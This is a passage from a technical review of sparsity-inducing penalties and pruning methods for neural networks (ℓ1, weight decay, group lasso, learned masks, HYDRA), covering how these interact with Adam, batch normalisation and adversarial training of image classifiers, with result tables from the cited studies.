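A weight that affects the loss more has larger gradients, which increase s and weaken the penalty. If the loss gradients have a typical size of 10⁻³ and average out to zero, the penalty moves the weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per step, or 0.26 over all of training. So under Adam, an ℓ1 penalty most strongly shrinks the weights that the loss is least sensitive to. Even these weights don't settle at exactly zero. They cross zero by a few steps of up to 10⁻⁴ and turn back, so their magnitudes stay well under the cutoff of 10⁻³.

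The comparison is slightly unfair because people normally run plain gradient descent with a larger learning rate. At η = 0.1, its total would also be 0.26. The same λ can therefore be negligible or strong depending on the optimiser and its learning rate, so reporting λ alone does not specify the penalty's strength.

Soft-thresholding after an Adam step has the same problem, since a fixed threshold of ηλ would again be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. To keep the balance between loss and penalty, each weight's threshold must be divided by the same √s as its gradient.

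With Adam, even a penalty on squared weights can remove units. In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) trained networks on MNIST with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a penalty coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They counted a unit as removed if the norm of its incoming weights fell below 10⁻¹⁵.

| Training | Units removed | Accuracy |
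|---|---|---|
| Adam | 70.0% | 98.43% |
| RMSprop (similar to Adam, without m) | 65.2% | 98.31% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0% | 98.35% |
| Adam, no penalty | 0% | 98.45% |
| Adam, tanh units in place of ReLUs | 1.7% | 98.39% |

A ReLU that is off for nearly every image passes almost no loss gradient to its incoming weights, so the penalty makes up nearly all of the gradient g. Adam divides this tiny gradient by its own size, which keeps the update from being tiny too. In a trial with no loss gradient, a weight fell from 0.2 to about 10⁻¹⁰ and then oscillated around zero. Momentum descent only shrinks such a weight by a steady factor at each step. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the removed units already contributed little to the network's output.

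AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, does not apply this division to weight decay, so the decay again multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ. *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) used AdamW to compare penalties on a small network that predicts pancreatic cancer from health records.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Weights with magnitude of at least 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
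| Squared weights | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Squared weights | 50 | 96.0% |
| ℓ1 | 10⁻⁵ | 96.6% |
| ℓ1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.1% |
| ℓ1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7% |

A coefficient of 50 on the squared weights made the predictions clearly worse and still left almost every weight above 10⁻⁴. This experiment differed from the MNIST one in using tanh units as well as in its optimiser. The ℓ1 penalty did make most weights tiny, but the result was sensitive to the coefficient, and a fivefold increase took the network from almost dense to having mostly near-zero weights.

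### Weight decay as a penalty on whole units

Weight decay has a second, less obvious effect on ReLU networks. Take a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a, both vectors, and leave out its bias. Multiplying w by a positive number t and dividing a by t leaves the output unchanged, as before, but the unit's share of the penalty becomes

(λ/2)(t²‖w‖₂² + ‖a‖₂²/t²)

This is smallest when t² = ‖a‖₂/‖w‖₂, which makes the two norms equal, and its value is then

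λ‖w‖₂‖a‖₂

For example, if the norms are 4 and 1, the penalty is 8.5λ. Rescaling both norms to 2 reduces the penalty to 4λ, which is λ times the product of the original norms.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *PathProx* that training with weight decay has the same solutions, apart from rescaling, as training with a penalty on these products. The result holds at any depth if one pairs the layers so that each weight counts once. In a convolutional network, the unit is a channel, which consists of one filter and the weights applied to its output.

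The product measures a unit's strength and acts like an ℓ1 penalty on whole units, so removing a unit lowers the total objective if the unit reduces the loss too little for its strength. The penalty does not push single weights inside a surviving unit to exactly zero, because it applies an ℓ2 norm to them. This is why the third weight stayed nonzero in the three-feature example.

All this describes the best solution, which ordinary training seldom reaches. Weight decay shrinks both w and a by a factor at each step, so a useless unit's weights get smaller but never reach zero. Yang and colleagues instead rescale each w to length 1, moving the unit's scale into a, and then soft-threshold the length of a, which sets a to zero if its length is below the threshold. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes preliminary results in which this kind of proximal training gave sparser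 networks and matched or beat standard training with weight decay, especially when some training labels were wrong.

Ziyin and Wang apply the same identity to single weights. They write each weight as a product w = pq and put weight decay on the two factors. Since (λ/2)(p² + q²) is never less than λ|pq|, and equals it when |p| = |q|, this acts as an ℓ1 penalty on w but is differentiable everywhere, which makes it easier to minimise by gradient descent. They proved that every local minimum of the new objective corresponds to one of the original ℓ1-penalised objective, so the factorisation adds no bad solutions. In their test with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it made each training step less than 5% slower. They still suggest setting network weights smaller than 10⁻³ in magnitude to zero, because stopping training early and removing the remaining small weights saves time.

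Rescaling can also prevent an ℓ1 penalty from setting weights to zero. If the penalty applies to only one layer, training can shrink that layer's weights and enlarge the next layer's without changing the output or creating new zeros. Ziyin and Wang advise adding a small amount of weight decay to all the other layers to keep the model from diverging.

### How batch normalisation weakens a penalty

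Many networks apply batch normalisation to each pre-activation before the ReLU. During training, it subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor scales its pre-activations and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

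The network can therefore lower its penalty by shrinking all of a unit's incoming weights together, without setting any of them to zero. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) points out that these weights can in theory become infinitesimally small without changing the predictions. A cutoff such as 10⁻³ is then meaningless, since it may delete an important filter whose weights are small.

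Weight decay does change the speed of learning. When the output doesn't depend on the length of w, halving w doubles the gradient. The same learning rate then changes the direction of w four times as fast, because the step is twice as long and the vector half as long. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) describes this as a change in the effective learning rate, and *Norm matters* (2018) reproduced the effect of weight decay on training by adjusting the learning rate instead.

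*Learned Threshold Pruning* (2020) concludes that neither ℓ1 nor squared-weight penalties regularise such layers properly. That seems right for weight decay, because it shrinks every weight by the same factor. An ℓ1 step subtracts the same amount from each weight's magnitude, which is proportionally more for small weights, so it may still create zeros during training. But the objective gives no lasting reason to keep those zeros, because shrinking the whole weight vector lowers the penalty without raising the task loss.

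One remedy is to put the ℓ1 penalty on the scales γ, as *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* proposes. A γ of zero makes a channel's output constant, so one can remove the channel. But if the next layer also has batch normalisation, shrinking all of a layer's scales and shifts together again lowers the penalty without changing the network's output. Another remedy is to penalise the number of nonzero weights, which rescaling does not change.

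### Group lasso

Group lasso zeroes whole groups of weights by design. The penalty is λ times the sum of ‖w_G‖₂ over all groups G, where w_G is the vector of weights in one group. Its proximal step is

u = w_G − η × (loss gradient for the group), then w_G ← max(1 − ηλ/‖u‖₂, 0) u

For example, suppose a group lasso penalty with ηλ = 0.01 acts on a group with weights 0.03 and 0.04 and no loss gradient. The group's norm is 0.05, so the first step multiplies both weights by 0.8. The norm falls by 0.01 at each step, and both weights reach zero at the fifth step. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty would zero the smaller weight after three steps and the larger after four.

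The main decision is which weights to group. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, it has no effect on later layers and can be deleted. If its incoming weights are all zero, it still outputs the constant max(b, 0), where b is its bias, so deleting it requires adding that constant's contribution to the next layer's biases. One useful weight can keep the useless weights in its group from being set to zero.

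Like the ℓ1 penalty, group lasso leaves weights close to zero instead of exactly zero when it is optimised with gradient steps rather than proximal steps. The procedure in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference* (2020) deletes every unit whose norm is at most 0.001 after each epoch, then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy.

Adam complicates the proximal step because it scales each weight's update differently. Adjusting the threshold is enough for single weights, but the scaled problem for a group has no closed-form solution. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) therefore solves an equation in one unknown numerically for each group. It also shows that existing convergence results for proximal training still hold despite the small numerical error.

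### ℓ0 penalties with random gates

An ℓ0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each nonzero weight, whatever its size. In the earlier example with loss ½(w − c)², the weight stays at c if c²/2 > λ and becomes zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a weight with c = 1 stays at 1, while the ℓ1 penalty would reduce it to 0.9.

Gradient descent can't minimise this penalty directly, because the count is constant except where it jumps. A common way round is to multiply each weight by a random gate that is open (1) with probability πᵢ and closed (0) otherwise, and to minimise

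average of L(w₁z₁, w₂z₂, …) over random gates z + λ(π₁ + π₂ + …)

The expected number of open gates is a smooth function of the probabilities πᵢ. Many methods also replace the on/off gates with continuous ones during training so that gradients can pass through. If training succeeds, nearly every πᵢ ends close to 0 or 1, and the closed gates set their weights to exactly zero. Gates can also act on inputs or whole units.

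Methods with random gates require choosing how many gate patterns to draw per batch. Jia and Rinard note that a single draw gives noisy gradients, while several draws slow down training. They compared their own method, which has no random gates, with ProbMask, a leading method that does, on two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ProbMask took 1.4 and 1.9 times as long to train.

The second difficulty is converting the random gates into a fixed pattern at the end. ProbMask's accuracy fell sharply at this step without fine-tuning afterwards. The main cause was batch normalisation, whose stored averages no longer matched the network. Replacing them with the averages of each test batch raised mean accuracy by 12.9% to 17.8%, depending on the network and dataset.

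The gates may also fail to settle near 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard counted a mask as converged if at most a fifth of its values lay between 0.15 and 0.85. When they used random gates to select input features, only 8.9% of the masks converged, compared with 75% for their own method.

### Learned masks

A mask can do the same job without randomness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced one called BinMask for networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each weight has two trainable numbers, W and M, and the network uses

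sign(W) × (sign(M) + 1)/2

where sign(0) counts as 1. M decides whether the weight is present, and W decides its sign. For ordinary networks, W itself takes the place of sign(W), so the weight equals W when M ≥ 0 and exactly zero when M < 0.

The step function that converts M to the mask has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradients cannot pass through it to train M. BinMask therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the step function when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients. M then rises if restoring the weight would lower the loss. While a weight is masked, the loss gradient for W is zero, so W keeps its old value, apart from any weight decay, and the weight can return with that value later.

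Something also has to push M down. In the 2020 version, weight decay acts only on positive entries of M, usually with a coefficient of 10⁻⁷ for convolutional networks, because decay on negative entries would pull removed weights back towards the value at which they return. Decay alone never carries M past zero, so the loss or the optimiser's overshoot has to make it negative. The 2023 version instead adds a constant λ to the gradient of M when the weight is present, and nothing when it is masked. M starts at 0.3 and Adam's learning rate for it is at most 10⁻³, so masking a weight with a negligible loss gradient takes about 300 steps.

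In their 2020 experiments, Jia and Rinard wanted zeros in every layer. The earlier method for these networks, ternary quantisation, sets a weight to zero when |W| falls below a threshold T, and uses an ℓ1 penalty to push weights towards zero. T and the penalty coefficient both affect the number of zeros, so one has to tune them together. On a small MNIST network trained without attacks, ternary quantisation and Jia and Rinard's method produced similar total numbers of zeros but distributed them very differently across layers.

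| Method | Layer 1 (convolutional) | Layer 2 (convolutional) | Layer 3 (fully connected) | Layer 4 (output) | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary quantisation | 16% | 40% | 84% | 36% | 81% |
| BinMask | 91% | 90% | 83% | 92% | 84% |

The third layer holds most of the weights, so the total mostly reflects that layer and doesn't show how dense the others are under ternary quantisation. The balanced network was also far faster to verify.

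Masks also produce sparsity without adversarial training. In 2023, Jia and Rinard trained and tested the CIFAR networks without attacks, with λ at 0 or 10⁻⁷, and reached up to 97% sparsity with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Training took 3% to 11% longer than for a dense network.

BinMask has more settings than an ℓ1 penalty: the coefficient λ, the starting value of M, its limits and learning rate, and how long the mask stays frozen at the start (by default, the first tenth of training). On small datasets, Jia and Rinard lowered the starting value to 0.02 because the network otherwise overfitted before any mask entry had changed. They also found it hard to reach an exact number of zeros by adjusting λ. The mask can change at every step, so the result may depend on when training stops. The straight-through estimator has little theoretical justification, though it often works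 well in practice.

### The penalties compared

| Method | What it sets to zero | Settings | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Nothing exactly; useless ReLU units fade as a whole | Coefficient, learning rate | Leaves single weights in place; with batch normalisation, mainly changes the speed of learning |
| ℓ1 with gradient steps | Nothing exactly; makes many single weights near-zero | Coefficient, optimiser, cutoff | Has almost no effect if the steps are too small; needs a cutoff; batch normalisation weakens it |
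| ℓ1 with soft-thresholding | Single weights | Coefficient, threshold matched to the optimiser | Shrinks useful weights; noisy batches revive zeros; batch normalisation weakens it |
| Group lasso with proximal steps | Whole units or channels | Choice of groups, coefficient, numerical solver if used with Adam | Leaves surviving groups dense; batch normalisation weakens it |
| ℓ0 with random gates | Single weights, inputs or units | Coefficient, number of draws per batch, fine-tuning | Noisy gradients; gates that don't settle; loss of accuracy when the pattern becomes fixed |
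| Learned masks (BinMask) | Single weights or inputs | Coefficient, starting value, limits and learning rate of the mask, frozen period | Approximate gradients; late changes to the mask; exact sparsity is hard to set |

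## Training with an attack and a sparsity penalty together

To combine adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty, one adds the penalty to the adversarial loss. With W for all the weights, not counting the biases, the objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ‖W‖₁

The penalty does not contain δ, so it lies outside the inner maximum. For fixed weights, PGD follows the same gradient and finds the same perturbation whatever the value of λ. The penalty takes effect only in the weight update. One training step goes as follows:

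1. Run PGD on the current network to get the perturbed image x + δ.
2. Hold δ fixed and compute the slope g of the loss at x + δ for each weight.
3. Add λ sign(w) to each g and let the optimiser update the weights. With soft-thresholding, update with g alone and then apply the threshold.

The penalty therefore affects the attack only indirectly, by changing the weights used to compute the next attack. Over many thousands of steps, this can produce a very different network with different vulnerabilities.

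### Where the penalty and the attack agree

In the first layer, a small ℓ1 norm limits how far an attacker can shift a unit's output. A unit with incoming weights w computes w·x + b, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift this by at most ε‖w‖₁, just as in a linear classifier. If all 16 weights of a 4 × 4 filter equal 0.1, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift its output by 0.16. A filter with a single nonzero weight of 0.4 has the same Euclidean norm, but the same attacker can shift its output by only 0.04. The ℓ1 penalty is also smaller for the single-weight filter, at 0.4λ instead of 1.6λ. The robust MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues had single-weight filters even though they were trained without a sparsity penalty.

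The connection is looser in deeper layers. Suppose a second-layer unit has incoming weights vᵢ from first-layer units with weights wᵢ. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the attacker can shift the second-layer unit by at most

ε Σᵢ |vᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖₁

Smaller weights in either layer lower this limit, but the attacker reaches it only if a single perturbation is the worst one for every first-layer unit. In the earlier example, with hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and output weights of ½, the limit is 2ε. But when both units are on, the output is x₁, which the attacker can shift by only ε.

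### Where they conflict

The same example shows how zeroing a weight can make a network less robust. Setting the weight of −1 to zero reduces the ℓ1 norm, but that weight had been cancelling another one. Without it, the output becomes x₁ + ½x₂, which the attacker can shift by 1.5ε. Training can repair such damage by adjusting the remaining weights, if there are enough of them.

In larger networks, adversarial training conflicts with sparsity because it needs more capacity. In *HYDRA* (2020), Sehwag, Wang and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks in which 75% of the weights were zero from the start. The sparse network kept 92% of the dense network's accuracy with ordinary training, but only 74% of the dense network's PGD accuracy with adversarial training at ε = 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) recommends pruning a large network during adversarial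 training rather than training a small one from scratch.

Adversarial training may also leave fewer weights that are easy to remove. In *Robust Sparse Regularization*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2019) plotted the weights in the second convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and fewer were near zero after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This contradicts the general claim by Xiao and colleagues that adversarial training improves weight sparsity, but agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's filter counts for CIFAR-10. A sparsity penalty therefore has to shrink more weights to zero on CIFAR-10 than the MNIST results suggest.

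### The recipe of Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues wanted robust networks that an exact verifier could handle. Their network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units before the output. The training procedure is:

1. Set the ℓ1 coefficient λ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for MNIST or 1 × 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10.
2. Attack each batch with PGD. Start with perturbations of size 0.01, raise the size linearly to ε over the first half of training, and keep it at ε for the second half.
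3. Add the ℓ1 penalty to the loss on the perturbed images and update the weights using Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Continue for 70 epochs on MNIST or 250 on CIFAR-10.
4. After training, set every weight with magnitude below 10⁻³ to zero.

Adding the steps one at a time gave the following results for MNIST at ε = 0.1. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
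|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% |
| With the ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% |
| With the penalty and small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 95.38% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. On this easy task, sparsity did almost no harm, and the final network was far quicker to verify. Xiao and colleagues did not report what share of the weights became zero.

Xiao and colleagues increased the attack size gradually to help training converge, a method they took from earlier work on certified training. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, the attack grows by about 0.0026 per epoch and reaches full size after 35 epochs. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the schedule can't be exactly as they describe it, because the attack would start at 0.01 and have to shrink to 2/255, or about 0.008. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a smaller starting value.

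The penalty acts at full strength from the start, while the attack is still weak. Under Adam, it can bring a small weight to zero within the first epoch if the weight's loss gradient is negligible. Training may therefore shrink weights that only a strong attack would make useful. These weights can still grow back, because an ℓ1 gradient step doesn't freeze them at zero. But if a ReLU outputs zero for every image, its incoming weights receive no loss gradient and cannot recover. Xiao and colleagues did not compare this setup with one in which the penalty starts later.

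They chose the ℓ1 coefficient λ by trying several values and keeping the largest that did not hurt accuracy on the clean test set. This takes little compute because it requires no attacks. However, using the test images both to choose λ and to measure the result can make the result look slightly too good, which a separate validation set would avoid. A more important weakness is that PGD accuracy can fall before clean accuracy does.

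Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measured this by deleting the smallest weights from an adversarially trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, without retraining it. PGD accuracy fell by 5% of its original value when 49% of the weights were deleted. Clean accuracy did not fall by the same proportion until 59% were deleted, so using clean accuracy alone to keep the loss within 5% would remove too many weights.

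Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how λ should change with ε. Xiao and colleagues used the same λ for MNIST at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, although a network usually needs more capacity to resist a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 they used one value for both 2/255 and 8/255. They reported no CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty, so its effect on PGD accuracy there is unknown. A safer rule is to choose the largest λ that keeps both clean and PGD accuracy within a fixed margin of the unpenalised network.

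**Setting small weights to zero.** The cutoff of 10⁻³ is safe only if the combined effect of the deleted weights is small. Suppose a unit loses 1,000 incoming weights just under the cutoff, each multiplying an activation of 0.5. If all the weights have the same sign, the unit's pre-activation changes by about 0.5, which could easily matter. If the signs are random, the change is typically around 0.016. The effect depends on the network, so one has to measure PGD accuracy again after this step. The MNIST networks passed this test without retraining.

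Besides making the weights sparse, Xiao and colleagues replaced any ReLU in their main networks that was on for fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and any that was off for fewer than 10% with the identity function. After this, clean accuracy was 98.94% and PGD accuracy was 95.12%.

### Robust Sparse Regularization

Rakin and colleagues tried a similar penalty on much larger CIFAR-10 networks and reported a gain in robustness as well as sparsity. Their method, Robust Sparse Regularization (RSR), minimises

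½ × (loss on clean images) + ½ × (loss on PGD images) + λ‖W‖₁

while adding random noise to the weights. Each weight w becomes w + αη, where η is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance as the weights of its layer. Training adjusts α, which has one value per output channel. After training, a cutoff γ sets small weights to zero and removes their noise. The remaining weights stay noisy when the network is in use.

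The attack was PGD with seven steps at ε = 8/255. Rakin and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵ for ResNet18 and VGG16 and to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for ResNet20, a much smaller network. To separate the effects of penalty and noise, they trained networks with neither, one or both, and then deleted the same share of weights from each. For ResNet18, with about 85% of the weights deleted, the results were:

| Training | Clean, before | PGD, before | Clean, after | PGD, after |
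|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 86.11% | 44.31% | 70.31% | 31.00% |
| With noise | 86.82% | 47.85% | 50.97% | 22.54% |
| With the ℓ1 penalty | 85.92% | 46.94% | 85.92% | 46.80% |
| With both (RSR) | 86.95% | 52.94% | 86.79% | 53.03% |

The penalty made the small weights safe to delete. Without it, deleting weights below the same cutoff lowered PGD accuracy by 13 points. Adversarial fine-tuning would probably have recovered part of that loss, but the penalised network needed no fine-tuning. The result also eases the worry that batch normalisation makes a cutoff meaningless, since the weights below it were dispensable in the penalised network.

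Whether the penalty improves robustness is less clear. Before pruning, the penalty raised PGD accuracy by 2.6 points on ResNet18 and 4.4 on VGG16, but lowered PGD accuracy by 0.8 points on ResNet20. The penalty may help large networks because they have spare capacity, but three networks are too few to establish this.

Most of RSR's advantage over the penalty alone seems to come from the noise. In a VGG16 trained with RSR and with half its weights deleted, PGD accuracy was 47.70% with noise at test time. Without it, accuracy was 41.61%, slightly below the 42.01% of the network trained with the ℓ1 penalty and no noise.

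Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because each gradient the attacker uses reflects one random draw. An attacker can counter this by averaging gradients over many draws. Rakin and colleagues offered some evidence that noise had not misled their tests, since the one-step attack did less damage than PGD, and attacks made on other networks did less damage than direct ones. These checks don't replace testing with a stronger attack. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that RSR was one of three tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. The noise is also an obstacle to verification, because the usual verifiers assume fixed weights.

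RSR could delete 85% of the weights in the full ResNet18 without loss, but only 63% at half width and 38% at quarter width, so sparsity figures from a large network don't apply to a small one.

### HYDRA

An ℓ1 penalty makes weights small and then relies on size to decide which ones to delete. HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, uses the adversarial loss to make that decision. It has no penalty. The user fixes the number k of weights to keep, and the method looks for a mask m of zeros and ones that solves

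min over m of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ] with at most k ones in m

Here θ ⊙ m means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask. The procedure is:

1. Train a dense network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one a score. The starting score is the weight divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer, times √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit.
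3. For 20 epochs, attack the network and train the scores. The forward pass uses only the weights whose scores have the largest magnitude, while the backward pass updates every score, so a deleted weight can return.
4. Fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially for 100 epochs.

The backward pass in step 3 resembles the one in BinMask. Because the starting scores are proportional to the weights, the first mask keeps the largest weights in each layer, and training improves on that choice. Random starting scores worked much worse. At 90% sparsity they gave a PGD accuracy of about 45%, lower than ordinary pruning by weight size.

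The comparison below is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training used 500,000 extra images with automatically generated labels, and the PGD attack used 50 steps and ten restarts. Scores are written as clean accuracy / PGD accuracy, in percent. The dense network scored 82.7 / 51.9.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
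| Deleting the smallest weights, then fine-tuning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

HYDRA's advantage is modest at 90% sparsity and large at 99%. It also persists under stronger attacks. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, lowered measured accuracy by less than four points for both the dense network and the network at 95% sparsity. Pruning reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, where ResNet50's PGD accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity with HYDRA, and to 19.6% with pruning by size.

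HYDRA kept some small weights and deleted some larger ones, so size is an imperfect measure of a weight's importance for robustness. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) argues that pruning guided by the adversarial loss can delete small weights that contribute to robustness, because training does not push the weights towards exactly zero. An ℓ1 penalty addresses this by shrinking weights during training, while the other weights can still adjust to compensate. HYDRA instead relies on its choice of mask and on fine-tuning.

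Choosing which weights to remove can produce much of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Sehwag and colleagues trained a mask on the adversarial loss for an ordinarily trained VGG16, leaving the weights unchanged. Removing half the weights with this mask raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for the dense network with adversarial training.

Neither study compares HYDRA with an ℓ1 penalty on the same network. HYDRA suits a project with a fixed size limit, since it sets the number of zeros exactly. The ℓ1 method is simpler and needs only one training run for each λ, but the final sparsity is hard to predict.

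### Later methods

The most common approach in the survey by Piras and colleagues, used by 11 of the 26 methods, is to rank weights or filters by some measure of importance to robustness. The measures vary, but at least five of the 11 methods, including HYDRA, train a score for each weight on a robust loss. Only two methods, RSR and TwinRep, shrink the weights with an explicit regulariser before deleting the smallest. TwinRep writes each weight as a product of two trained numbers during adversarial training. Ziyin and Wang used the same factorisation in place of an ℓ1 penalty.

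*Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) learns how much to delete from each layer as well as which weights to delete, whereas HYDRA deletes the same share from every layer. Learning the shares helped most at moderate to high sparsity, while learning the scores that determine which weights to delete became more important at extreme sparsity. Learning both worked best. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) extends this work to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. *S2AP* (2025) adds sharpness minimisation, which looks for scores that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

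These methods develop the choice of mask, and the plain ℓ1 penalty has received less attention.

### How training fails

If the penalty is too strong from the start, the network fails to fit even the clean training images. For ResNet20, Rakin and colleagues saw both clean and PGD accuracy fall once λ exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the extreme case, the network gives the same answer for every image, so both accuracies on CIFAR-10 are exactly 10%. Sehwag and colleagues got this result when they applied an older pruning method at 99% sparsity to MobileNet-v2, a network already designed to be compact. HYDRA reached 26.4% PGD accuracy on the same network.

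If training fails, repeating the run with λ = 0 can identify the cause. If the new run also fails, the attack is too strong for the network or the learning rate is wrong. If it succeeds, one can use a smaller λ or increase λ gradually during training, as Xiao and colleagues do with the size of the attack. Neither they nor Rakin and colleagues reported trying a gradual penalty.

A network's total sparsity can look reasonable even when one layer has lost all its weights. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues had to leave out the results for one network at 90% sparsity because pruning had removed every filter in some of its layers. If no connection bypasses the empty layer, the output no longer depends on the image. In a residual network such as ResNet18, bypass connections can carry the signal past the empty layer, so accuracy may fall only a little and the problem can go unnoticed. Counting the zeros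 in each layer is a reliable way to detect it. Using a single cutoff for the whole network does not prevent a layer from being emptied, because the typical size of weights differs between layers. HYDRA avoids the problem by removing an equal share of the weights in each layer.

Choosing a mask on the clean loss can raise clean accuracy, which makes any loss of robustness easy to miss. Sehwag and colleagues trained a mask for clean accuracy on their adversarially trained VGG16, without changing the remaining weights. With half the weights deleted, clean accuracy rose from 82.7% to 94.1%, close to the 95.0% of an ordinary network. They did not report PGD accuracy for this mask, but so large a gain suggests that the mask had undone much of the adversarial training.

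**Fine-tuning without an attack.** The symptom is the same, and here the damage to PGD accuracy is on record. In their 2019 experiments, Sehwag and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained VGG16 in 40 rounds, with five epochs of fine-tuning after each round. At 90% sparsity the results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, before pruning | 81.6% | 43.3% |
| Pruned, no fine-tuning | 10.0% | 10.0% |
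| Pruned, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Pruned, adversarial fine-tuning | 78.4% | 39.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the best clean accuracy but lost almost half of the PGD accuracy. When whole filters were removed instead of single weights, ordinary fine-tuning left a PGD accuracy of zero. The PGD attack had only ten steps, so the true accuracies under attack are probably lower throughout.

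Adversarial fine-tuning can also add robustness that a compressed network never had. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks* (2024) reports that this fine-tuning can make compressed networks comparably robust to adversarially trained ones, with less computation.

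## What sparsity does to accuracy under attack

Studies disagree about whether sparse networks are more robust than dense ones, partly because they differ in whether the zeros come from a penalty or from pruning, and in whether training includes attacks. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) pruned networks trained without attacks and concluded that moderate sparsity makes them more robust. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) also trained without attacks, but limited the ℓ1 norm of a linear first layer. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) and *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined pruning with adversarial training. The last column of the table compares each sparse classifier with a dense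 one.

| Source of zeros | Training | Study | Robustness of the sparse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Ordinary | *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (linear) | Error under attack of 43% instead of 99% |
| ℓ1 limit on first layer | Ordinary | Steunou and colleagues | Accuracy falls more slowly as attacks get stronger |
| Penalty | Adversarial | Xiao and colleagues | PGD accuracy almost unchanged on MNIST |
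| Penalty | Adversarial | Rakin and colleagues | Higher for two CIFAR-10 networks, lower for one |
| Pruning | Ordinary | Guo and colleagues | Higher at first, lower at extreme sparsity |
| Pruning | Adversarial | *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* | Close to a much wider dense network on MNIST |
| Pruning | Adversarial | Sehwag and colleagues (HYDRA) | Lower by 2.4 points at 90% sparsity |
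| Pruning | Adversarial | Wang and colleagues | Mostly lower on CIFAR-10, mostly higher on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Pruning | Adversarial | Chen and colleagues | Similar, at best 0.6 points higher |

No study in the table puts an ℓ1 penalty on all the weights of a deep network trained without attacks. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a penalty works too, but in their experiments they apply the ℓ1 penalty to the activations.

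### Linear classifiers

Guo and colleagues measured robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, which is the strongest possible attack on a two-class linear classifier. For ℓ2 attacks, they used the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, counting the distance as zero if the image was misclassified. If the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the distance for a correctly classified image is |w·x|/‖w‖₂.

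Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier has the same accuracy t on both. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the correctly classified inputs in each class. Then

accuracy under ℓ∞ attack ≤ (t/2) × w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

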